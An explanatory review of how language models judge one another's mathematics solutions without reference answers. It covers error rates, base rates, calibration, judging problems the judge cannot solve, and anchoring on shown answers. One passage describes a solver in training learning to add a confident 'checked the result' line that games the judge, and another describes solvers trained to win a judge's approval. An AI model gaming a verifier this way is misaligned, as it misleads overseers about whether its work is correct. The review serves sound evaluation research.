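# Can language models judge each other's solutions without an answer key?

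## Judging an answer without an answer key

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on a large amount of text and write text in reply to text. Given a mathematics problem, a model writes out a solution that ends with an answer. Researchers normally mark that answer by comparing it with a reference answer, the known correct answer that comes with the problem. When there is no reference answer, as is often the case, they can give the problem and the proposed solution to a language model and ask it whether the solution is correct. The model that writes the solution is called the solver (or generator in some papers), and the model that reads it is called the judge (or verifier in many papers). A judge that works without the reference answer is a reference-free judge. The same model can be both solver and judge.

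Suppose a teacher needs 100 pencils, and the shop sells them only in packs of 12, at 3 dollars a pack. Eight packs hold 96 pencils, so the teacher has to buy nine and pays 27 dollars. Five models try to work out what the teacher pays. Two of them write 27. The other three divide 100 by 12, multiply by 3 and write 25. Because 25 is a whole number, it is easy to miss that it includes the price of a third of a pack, which the shop doesn't sell. Now suppose nobody has worked out the answer beforehand, and someone must pick one of the five solutions.

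### Three ways to choose

The simplest procedure is to ask one judge for a verdict on one solution at a time. The judge usually writes some reasoning and finishes with "correct" or "incorrect". It judges the 25-dollar solution without reference to the other four, and its verdict depends on whether its reasoning identifies the problem with the packs.

An answer vote takes the most frequent final answer, so no judge has to read the reasoning. Here 25 wins by three to two, but it is wrong. When all the answers come from one model that has tried the problem many times, researchers call the vote self-consistency. Voting works well when wrong answers differ from each other but badly when they match, and different models do make some of the same errors.

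In peer grading, the models read one another's solutions and score, rank or vote on them. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), each of four models scored every solution on a scale such as 1 to 5, and the solution with the highest average was selected. A variant gives more weight to graders that seem reliable, and estimates their reliability from the scores alone. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), each model instead sees all the answers, including its own, shuffled and without names, and ranks them. Unlike an answer vote, peer grading can select one of the two 27-dollar solutions, because a minority answer can still earn the best marks. It can also select a wrong solution that is well written.

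### Why anyone wants this

Models can produce solutions far faster than people can check them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used a public collection of solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 10,000 attempts at each. With enough attempts, at least one solution was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%. A good judge could have found correct solutions to many of the problems that the most common answer got wrong.

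Evaluation has the same need, and it is harder to meet there because an open research problem has, by definition, no reference answer. Language models are already used on such problems. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gathers 110 research questions in mathematics whose solutions appeared in 2026, and for 55 of them the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A computer can check a proof mechanically if both the problem and the proof are in a formal language such as Lean, but only 16% of the 12,151 problem records that Yao and colleagues collected come with a Lean statement. Earlier benchmarks of open problems kept to problems whose answers are easy to check once found, but *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that this restriction leaves out most research mathematics. For the rest, somebody has to read the solution, and a language model judge can at least do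 the first reading.

A judge's verdicts can also replace the answer key in training, where a solver attempts practice problems and receives a reward for each correct solution. In self-play training, models supply both the solutions and the verdicts. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small solver, Qwen3-1.7B, on the verdicts of a much larger judge. The solver's accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after the same training with the real answer key. The method still used some labels, because Agnihotri and Kapoor had first adjusted the judge's confidence on 1,024 marked solutions from other models.

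### Error rates and the base rate

A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. Some papers report the true-negative rate, the share of wrong solutions the judge rejects, which equals 1 − FPR.

A high TPR means little on its own, because a judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 1. Discrimination takes both rates into account by subtracting FPR from TPR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report it under its statistical name, Youden's index. It is zero for a judge that accepts everything or tosses a coin. In Iyengar's figures for a pool of eight language-model judges on MATH500, the judges accepted 93.1% of correct solutions but also 50.7% of wrong ones, so their discrimination was about 0.42.

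Someone who uses a judge wants to know how likely an accepted solution is to be correct. Precision measures this as the share of accepted solutions that are correct. It depends on both the judge and the base rate, which is the share of all candidate solutions that are correct.

If a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 is given 100 solutions, 20 of them correct, it accepts 18 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, so its precision is 18/42, or 43%. If 80 of the 100 are correct, the same judge accepts 72 correct solutions and 6 wrong ones, and its precision rises to 92%. Its approval is therefore least reliable when correct solutions are rare, as they are on hard problems, where people would most like to rely on it.

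The general rule is easiest to see in odds. If a share *p* of the candidates is correct, then

$$\frac{\text{accepted and correct}}{\text{accepted and wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The judge in the example multiplies the odds by three, so odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, and odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1.

Drawing more solutions does not raise accuracy above the judge's precision. Suppose the solver is right 20% of the time on every problem, and someone draws ten solutions to a problem and submits one at random from those the judge accepts. The chance that at least one of the ten is correct is 89%, but by Iyengar's formula for this procedure, the chance that the submitted one is correct is 42.7%. With a thousand solutions it would be 42.9%, the same as the judge's precision.

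Results from real judges on hard questions show the effect, but they are easy to misread. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted judges that could screen answers to 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. They tested the judges on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult expert-written test, and withheld its answers. Their reported accuracy, precision and TPR imply that about 65 of the 500 candidate answers were correct, a base rate of 13%, and also give the counts below.

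| Judge (2025 models) | Correct answers accepted, of 65 | Wrong answers accepted, of 435 | Discrimination | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one plain question | 59 | 386 | 0.02 | 13% |
| o3, one plain question | 51 | 195 | 0.34 | 21% |
| Multi-step checks by two models, both must agree | 16 | 24 | 0.19 | 40% |

Claude's precision was 13%, the same as accepting every answer unread would have given, so it had almost no discrimination as a judge. o3's precision was low mainly because few of the candidates were correct. With the same two error rates and 80% of the candidates correct, its precision would be about 87%. The two-model procedure has nearly twice o3's precision despite lower discrimination, because precision depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, while discrimination depends on the difference. However, the procedure rejects three quarters of the correct answers.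 That may be worthwhile when an expert must spend an afternoon on each accepted answer, but not when correct answers are especially valuable.

A judging procedure of this kind accepted 144 answers to the unanswered questions. People managed to check 91 of them and found 10 correct. The same arithmetic applies outside mathematics. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests models that look for invented references in scientific papers, and estimates that if 2% of references are fake, only about 16% of the flags raised by even the best independent checker are right.

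The example holds the judge's error rates fixed while the base rate changes, but in practice both change. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics solutions from solvers of different strength. It accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by a weak solver, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. A judge's TPR and FPR therefore depend on the solver and the set of problems, so it is risky to apply them to another setting.

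### Confidence that means what it says

Many judges can give a confidence as well as a verdict, such as an 80% chance that the solution is correct. A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the solutions it rates at 80% are correct, and likewise for other confidence levels. Calibration is a separate property from being a good judge.

Suppose 100 solutions are being judged and half are correct. A judge that rates every solution at 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point with a model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time. A different judge rates every correct solution at 99% and every wrong one at 90%. It is very poorly calibrated, since none of the solutions it rates at 90% is correct, but accepting only ratings above 95% gets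 every case right. Accepting every rating above 50%, the natural threshold for a probability, would accept all 100 solutions, and the verdicts would have no discrimination.

Confidence scores can rank solutions well even when the yes-or-no verdicts drawn from them are poor, so researchers measure the ranking separately. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the usual measure, AUROC, as a bet. Someone draws one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bets that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

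Measurements also show that one confidence signal can be better calibrated than another yet worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared ways of telling whether small Qwen2.5 models had answered a question correctly, including the confidence the model stated in words, converted to a probability, and the agreement among ten answers to the same question. On 842 questions, stated confidence had about half the calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), mostly because it stayed close to the average success rate. Agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it also did better on the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and poor separation. These models had at most 7 billion parameters and rated their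 own answers, so the sizes of the gaps may not transfer to a large judge reading someone else's work. Even for such a judge, though, low calibration error probably isn't enough to show that it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes from earlier work that judges are usually overconfident. This is hard to correct permanently, partly because the base rate, the share of solutions that are correct, varies between problem sets. In the worked example, an accepted solution has a 92% chance of being right on the easy set and 43% on the hard set, so a judge whose confidence fits the easy set will be overconfident on the hard one. Agnihotri and Kapoor found something similar with their carefully adjusted judge. On problems that the solver mostly failed, its average confidence was 0.28, but only 0.17 of the solutions were correct. The lower base rate pushes toward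 overconfidence, though the judge may also have been worse at reading solutions to hard problems.

### What a verdict has to do

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures what a verdict adds beyond the solver's own accuracy. Its measure, verifier gain, is the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy, and it is positive exactly when the TPR exceeds the FPR. The judge in the worked example gains 23 points when 20 solutions in 100 are correct and 12 points when 80 are, so it helps more on the hard set even though its approval is less trustworthy there. Claude's plain verdicts on Humanity's Last Exam gained about a quarter of a point. A judge can be right most of the time on easy problems and still add nothing if the solver was nearly always right anyway.

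A judge's measured error rate may not hold once a solver is trained on its verdicts, because it was measured on solutions that weren't written to win the judge's approval. At first, the judge's discrimination (TPR minus FPR) determines how strongly training favours correct solutions. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a correct solution earns 0.6 more reward on average than a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers in training, conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down, while false acceptances that the solver can learn to trigger can stall it or make it collapse. Suppose most of the wrong solutions that the judge accepts end with a confident line about having checked the result. A solver in training can learn to add that line to everything it writes. If this raises the FPR to 0.9, equal to the TPR, the reward no longer favours correct solutions.

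## Can a judge check a solution to a problem it cannot solve?

For some problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by hand means trying one prime after another, but checking that 89 times 97 equals 8,633 takes a minute. Checking a finished Sudoku means reading through its 27 rows, columns and boxes, however long the puzzle took to solve. Solutions to some problems that nobody has solved are also easier to check than to find. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes HorizonMath, a test in which a program checks proposed solutions to open problems. GPT-5.4 Pro found new solutions to three of them, including an exact formula for an integral, which the program could compare with a precise numerical value.

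*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends this expectation to written solutions. It treats a solution as a route through a network in which every link is a valid step of reasoning. The judge only has to check the links in a route that the solver had to find, so a model might recognise a correct solution that it would struggle to produce.

There is also good reason to expect the opposite. If a problem asks how many ways there are to seat some guests, and the proposed answer is 1,344, the judge cannot tell from the number alone whether it is right. It has to follow the reasoning or redo the count. Following the reasoning may not be enough. In the pencil problem, all the arithmetic in the 25-dollar solution is correct, but the solution leaves out the fact that the shop sells only whole packs. A judge that notices this has nearly solved the problem itself.

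### Early tests

In a small experiment in *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo judge its own answers and those of Claude 3 Opus to questions from three school mathematics competitions (AMC, AIME and SMC) and to zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who likes what. GPT-4-Turbo misjudged about 38% of the AMC answers and 44% of the zebra answers. They concluded that language models were not suitable judges for hard mathematics and logic.

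Their error rates and scores also imply how the mistakes divided between correct and wrong answers:

| Questions | GPT-4-Turbo's own score | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 54% | 35 of 55 | 18 of 44 | 0.23 |
| SMC | 71% | 15 of 22 | 4 of 12 | 0.35 |
| Zebra puzzles | 38% | 26 of 36 | 34 of 64 | 0.19 |
| AIME | 14% | 6 of 6 | 9 of 51 | 0.82 |

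GPT-4-Turbo did worse as a solver on AIME than on the other question sets, and better as a judge. This probably isn't evidence that it can judge solutions to problems it can't solve. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a judge that tries the problem and gets it wrong will rarely reach the same number as another wrong solution. It will reject that solution, and rejecting is usually right on AIME because nearly all the solutions were wrong. The six correct answers, four of them GPT-4-Turbo's own, were probably to the easiest questions. Two wrong answers match much more often on AMC and SMC questions, which have five options each, and on zebra puzzles, which have a handful of possible answers. White and colleagues called their study preliminary, and they made an exception for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

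Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *JudgeBench*, on the assumption that a model that only sometimes solves a question will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and made 350 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct answer consistently. GPT-4o did so for 57% of the pairs.

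Tan and colleagues then had four models solve the same questions. Overall, each model's score as a judge was close to its score as a solver, but the gap varied by subject. In mathematics, all four did better as judges. GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 38% and judged 64% correctly. In coding, all four did worse as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a working program for 88% of the problems but picked the working program out of two only 64% of the time.

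The mathematics result is weaker than it looks, because a judge choosing between two answers can often guess correctly, while a solver usually can't. The coding result is harder to attribute to guessing, which favours the judge there too. At least for these models, being able to solve a problem did not guarantee being able to judge solutions to it.

The assumption behind the test did get some support. When Tan and colleagues made new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. The scores of four other judges also fell, but by only 1 to 7 points. Claude had particular trouble judging pairs for questions that it answered inconsistently itself.

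### The same judge on questions it got right and wrong

A model that solves more problems than another may judge better for an unrelated reason, such as following instructions more carefully. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing how well each judge graded answers to questions it had solved with how well it graded answers to questions it had not. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, many involving calculation, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers, which established which questions each model had solved. Five of the models then judged the answers.

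The study measures agreement between judge and experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters because two markers who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, even though their kappa is zero. In an audit of 21 language-model judges, *Reliability without Validity* found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

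The table gives kappa for judges marking one answer at a time.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it answered wrongly, no reference | Questions it answered wrongly, expert's reference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

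Four of the five judges agreed much less with the experts on questions the judges themselves had got wrong. For the fifth, Yi, which was the weakest, the difference is within the margin of error. The main reason for the drop is probably that the judges had no correct answer to compare with, rather than that harder questions have answers that are harder for anyone to mark. When GPT-4o was given an expert's reference answer, its kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same questions and the same answers (last column).

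Writing its own reference answer made GPT-4o's performance as a judge depend more on whether it could solve the question. When it used that reference to choose between two answers, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong and rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had got right.

### Fifteen models as solvers and judges

Zhou and colleagues ran the most systematic of these studies. They had 14 open models, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o both solve problems and judge solutions. The mathematics part has 2,347 problems, from school word problems to competition questions. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and its pass rate on that problem is the share of attempts that were correct. A problem's difficulty is the average pass rate of all 15 models, so a lower number means a harder problem.

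From each set of 64 solutions, the researchers drew eight for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible. This keeps the base rate near one half, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything on easy problems. They summarize performance with balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate. It equals (1 + discrimination)/2, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0.65 means a discrimination of 0.30.

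As problems got harder, the share of correct solutions that judges accepted (the TPR) fell steadily in every model family. The share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend, so the extra mistakes on hard problems were mostly correct solutions that the judge rejected.

The solver's strength, by contrast, made little difference to the TPR, which was mostly above 0.7 and rose toward 1 for the strongest solvers, but it had a large effect on how often judges caught errors. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The comparison used only problems on which every solver had produced at least one wrong solution, so the strong solver's errors did not come from a harder set of problems.

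To find out why, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors: contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes, or a missing final answer. These became rarer as solvers got stronger. When a strong solver is wrong, it is more likely to have overlooked a case early on and reasoned consistently from there, so the judge finds nothing wrong with the later steps. A judge can catch a contradiction without being able to solve the problem, but noticing a missing case often requires that ability. A judge can therefore catch a weak solver's errors on problems it cannot solve itself, but this advantage disappears as solvers improve.

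The third result concerns the judge's own ability. Averaged over all the mathematics problems, judges with higher pass rates had higher balanced accuracy, in nearly a straight line. Separating the problems by difficulty gives a less simple picture:

- On medium problems, with an average pass rate of 40% to 50%, the line stays nearly straight, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, with an average pass rate of 10% to 30%, judging improves at first and then levels off at a balanced accuracy of about 0.65.
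- On the easiest problems, solving ability no longer separates the judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

Because of this levelling off, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger GPT-4o as the judge barely improved the accuracy of the accepted solutions on the hardest problems. Zhou and colleagues think this is because even the best solvers among their 15 models solved no more than about 60% of such problems. If they are right, the limit comes from these models rather than from judging in general, and a judge that solved nearly all of the same problems should do much better.

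### Solving the problem and comparing answers

Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrongful rejections to judges' tendency to work out their own answer before giving a verdict and compare it with the solution's, although the instructions ask only for an evaluation. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of Bob's six balls are the same colour, and returning either one makes the bags match again, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small solver, got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed that returning either of two of the six balls would work, but then said Bob had to return the same ball Alice had moved, gave the answer as 1/5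 and rejected the solution.

The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini examine the cases where GPT-4o, acting as judge, rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of these cases, and the share was lower on easier problems.

That supports the explanation without proving it. The figure comes from one judge, and another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, did the labelling. It counted any reasoning that contradicted the known answer as a mistake, but a judge that rejects a correct answer will often contradict it somewhere, whether or not its own solution caused the rejection. The other 61% need a different explanation. Some may be fair criticism, because the study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a judge is marked wrong for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

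A simple model shows what this way of judging would lead to. Suppose a judge does nothing except solve the problem and accept solutions that agree with its answer. Let *s* be the chance that it solves the problem, and let *m* be the chance that its answer, when wrong, matches the wrong solution in front of it. Then

$$\text{TPR} = s, \qquad \text{FPR} = (1-s)\,m, \qquad \text{discrimination} = s - (1-s)\,m$$

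If the judge never solves the problem, *s* is zero and the discrimination is −*m*, which is negative whenever wrong answers can coincide and zero otherwise. Zhou and colleagues found negative discrimination on hard logic questions, where balanced accuracy fell below 0.5, the score of a coin toss. Some of those questions have three options. On these, a judge that always picks a wrong option rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25. In mathematics, where wrong answers seldom coincide, a judge that is always wrong would reject almost every solution and score about 0.5.

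The model also gives a baseline for real judges. On medium mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B had a pass rate of about 0.8. Solving each problem and comparing answers would give it a balanced accuracy of 0.90 if its wrong answers never matched the solver's wrong answers, and 0.80 if they always did. Its measured balanced accuracy was about 0.75. These are rough averages, but they suggest that the judge did not fully use its ability to solve the problems.

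One likely reason is that a judge does less work to reach a verdict than to solve the problem. In a comparison on fairly easy problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 482 tokens (pieces of words) to solve a problem and 193 to judge a solution. Another is that the judge reads the proposed solution before working out its own and may be swayed by it, which researchers can test by making the judge give its own answer first. Zhou and colleagues tried a related change, telling Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before judging. It still recognised correct solutions less reliably when the problems were hard and caught errors less reliably when the solver was strong.

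### Failing once and failing every time

Saying that a judge "cannot solve" a problem can mean that it failed a single attempt or that it would fail almost every time. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time will probably fail a single attempt, but it has a fair chance of working out the answer while judging someone else's solution. A model that would fail a thousand attempts is very unlikely to do so. The claim that models can check what they cannot solve is interesting mainly when the judge would fail almost every time.

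The early studies mostly concern problems that the judge can sometimes solve. Krumdick and colleagues sorted questions by a single answer from each judge, so their "wrong" group includes questions that the judge would often get right on another try. If anything, this makes their result more striking, since agreement with the experts dropped sharply on that group even though the judge could solve some of the questions in it. In JudgeBench, GPT-4o answered every question correctly at least once.

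Sixty-four attempts show much more reliably than one whether a model can solve a problem. A model with a pass rate of only 5% has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so a model that fails all 64 very probably has a pass rate below 5%. Zhou and colleagues collected 64 attempts for every model and problem, but they grouped the problems by the average pass rate of all 15 models, not by each judge's own pass rate. Their hard problems therefore include many that a strong judge can solve. In the band where the average pass rate was 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. With those pass rates, even a judge that only solved the problem itself and compared answers could reach that accuracy, provided its wrong answers rarely matched the wrong answers it was judging.

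These results show that judging gets less reliable as the judge becomes less reliable at solving. They don't settle whether a judge can still tell correct solutions from wrong ones on problems it never solves. To test that, researchers would have to take the problems on which a judge failed all 64 attempts and see whether it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Neither rejections nor acceptances alone would show much, because a judge that compares each solution with its own rejects nearly everything on such problems, and a judge may also accept whatever is well written.

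### Reasoning models and the newer evidence

Most of the judges so far were ordinary chat models, which write a short explanation before the verdict. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length first, do better. On JudgeBench, o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, judged 71%, 77% and 81% of the pairs correctly at low, medium and high reasoning effort. About three quarters of the improvement came from logic and coding questions. Its score rose from 69% to 90% on logic questions, but only from 63% to 68% on questions of academic knowledge. This fits the idea that judging involves solving, since extra reasoning helps more when the judge can work out the answer than when it has to know a fact.

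Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The judges were again worse at recognising correct solutions to hard problems and at catching the errors of strong solvers, though the second effect was smaller. Unlike the ordinary models, they also got better at rejecting wrong solutions as problems became easier. The two main patterns also appeared with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the judge.

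Models may differ less in how well they judge solutions than in how well they solve problems. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared smaller models with the strongest ones at checking proofs and found their balanced accuracy within about 10% of each other, even though the strongest models are better at solving problems. The smaller models changed their verdicts more often when asked again. With a set of prompts, each aimed at a particular kind of mistake, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better prompts raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% without making the models better at mathematics, so at least part of their earlier weakness lay in how they judged. The comparison doesn't separate the proofs each judge could have written from those it couldn't, so it doesn't show how much better a model can be at judging than at solving.

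Training can also improve judging directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models that practised checking their own solutions became much more accurate at it, including on solutions by a different model. When given the beginning of a solution with a planted error, they recovered more often than models that had practised only solving. Practice at solving had not taught the same skill. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' study, where two models that could solve nearly all the easy problems still differed as judges. But the models that practised checking also became better solvers, so their improvement as judges does not show that they could check solutions to problems they could not solve.

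## What leads a judge to accept a wrong solution

Judges accept wrong solutions even to problems they can solve. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to MATH500 problems but rejected only 16.2% of correct ones. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to each mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. Their four best judges recognised over 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct, but had the most trouble with pairs in which both were wrong.

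Some judges instead reject many correct solutions. AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematics solutions, accepted only 2.0% of a set of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Changing the wording of the instructions can also move the same judge from rejecting almost everything to accepting almost everything. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B judge computer programs. Under a strict prompt, it accepted none of the wrong programs and 10% of the correct ones. Under a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was therefore at most 10 percentage points under either prompt.

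A stricter prompt or a higher threshold for acceptance can offset simple leniency. A judge is harder to correct when it relies on the answer it is shown, on good writing, or on the solution's similarity to its own way of solving problems.

### Seeing the answer before working it out

A judge normally reads the proposed answer before working on the problem itself. Psychologists call people's tendency to keep an estimate close to a number they have just seen anchoring, and researchers now use the term for judges whose verdicts are influenced by the answer they are reading. In the pencil problem, a judge that follows the 25-dollar solution line by line will find no errors in the arithmetic, while one that first works out the price itself may account for the pencils being sold in whole packs.

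Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the small model Qwen3-4B as the judge. The wrong answers came from a solver that had learned in training to produce answers this judge would accept, so the judge was unusually likely to accept them. The judge had accepted 65% of the solver's wrong answers even before that training.

| What the judge had to do | Wrong answers accepted |
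|---|---|
| Score the answer it saw | 89% |
| Solve the problem itself before scoring, and reject if unsure | 71.9% |
| Write down its own answer first, with the proposed answer still visible, and accept only a match | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the proposed answer, and accept only a match | 1.0% |

The last row comes from the full test set of 1,319 problems and the others from a sample of 128. About 90 of the 128 answers were wrong, so 1.2% is a single mistake by the judge. When the judge solved the problems blind, it accepted 97% of the correct answers, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. Its discrimination was 0.96, compared with 0.06 when it scored the answers it saw. Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much, from 0.08 to 0.91, when it had to write its own answer first. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, still accepted 77% of the wrong answers when it scored them in the ordinary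 way.

Zhou concludes that the main factor is whether the judge commits to its own answer, and that hiding the proposed answer adds little. The experiment supports this, but the gap between 71.9% and 1.2% probably has more than one cause. The standard judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions asked only for two scores and an explanation, in that order. The request to solve the problem first was added to those instructions, so the judge may have had nowhere to write out a solution before scoring. The commit-first test also changed the acceptance rule by requiring the proposed answer to match the judge's own. Even without that rule, a judge with more room to reason might have done much better than 71.9%.

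A second experiment has the same difficulty. Zhou had Qwen3-4B judge wrong answers by another solver, Gemma-3-12B, after similar training. In two training runs, it accepted 62% and 64% of them when it scored the answers it was shown, and at most 1% when it solved the problems without seeing those answers. But it had 2,048 tokens to work with when solving blind. Whichever cause matters more, telling a judge to solve the problem does not guarantee that it will, and having it write down its own answer makes it possible to check whether it did.

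### The independence bound

Zhou also derives a limit on how often an independent judge can accept wrong answers. Suppose a judge settles on its own answer without any influence from the proposed one and accepts only if the two match. When the proposed answer is wrong, the judge can accept it only by arriving at the same wrong answer, which means it has made a mistake itself. If *s* is the judge's solving accuracy on the problems where the proposed answer is wrong, then

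$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{judge gives the same wrong answer}) \;\le\; P(\text{judge gives any wrong answer}) = 1 - s$$

This is the solve-and-compare formula from the previous section, FPR = (1 − *s*)*m*, with *m*, the chance that two wrong answers match, equal to 1.

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the GSM8K problems, so its ceiling is about 7%. Its measured FPR of 1.2% is well below that because it seldom made the same mistakes as the solver. The 71.9% is ten times the ceiling, so a judge that solved the problems independently and compared answers could not have produced it. To run this test on another judge, researchers need to measure its FPR and solving accuracy on a sample of problems with known answers. They should take the accuracy from the problems where the proposed answers are wrong, because those are usually harder and an average over all problems would understate the ceiling.

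The size of the excess also gives a lower bound on the influence. If the FPR exceeds the ceiling by Δ, the judge's own answer and the proposed answer share at least 2Δ² nats of information. Here Δ is about 0.65, so they share at least 0.84 nats (1.2 bits), slightly more than the answer to one yes-or-no question can provide.

Zhou notes that this last calculation assumes the judge solved the problem and compared answers as instructed. So an FPR above the ceiling may mean that the proposed answer biased the judge's own working toward it, or that the judge never solved the problem and approved whatever looked reasonable. An FPR below the ceiling proves little about a weak judge. A judge that solves only 20% of the problems has a ceiling of 80%, and it could be heavily anchored without exceeding it.

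### False model solutions in physics marking

Much stronger models also rely on a solution they are shown. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to school and textbook physics questions. Three people had marked the same answers. Each model marked every answer without a reference solution, with the correct one, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by corrupting the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten.

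The table gives the average difference from the human marks, as a share of the marks available.

| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Average mark of all five | 12.7% | 8.3% | 31.6% |

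All five models judged answers less accurately when shown a false solution than when shown none. Many of the errors were marks near zero for correct answers that disagreed with the false solution, so the models erred largely by rejecting correct work. The study is therefore evidence that strong models defer to a text they are shown, but only indirect evidence that they accept wrong answers.

Some of that deference came from the prompt's instructions, which were to mark by comparison with the supplied solution, to be strict, and to give a mark straight away without written reasoning. The models' marks still reflected the physics to some extent, since the correlation between their average mark and the human ranking of the answers fell only from 0.85 without a solution to 0.77 with a false one.

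Earlier scores can also anchor a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that they compromise a judge's independence, in tests where researchers assigned the scores at random so that they carried no information about the answer being judged.

### Convincing writing

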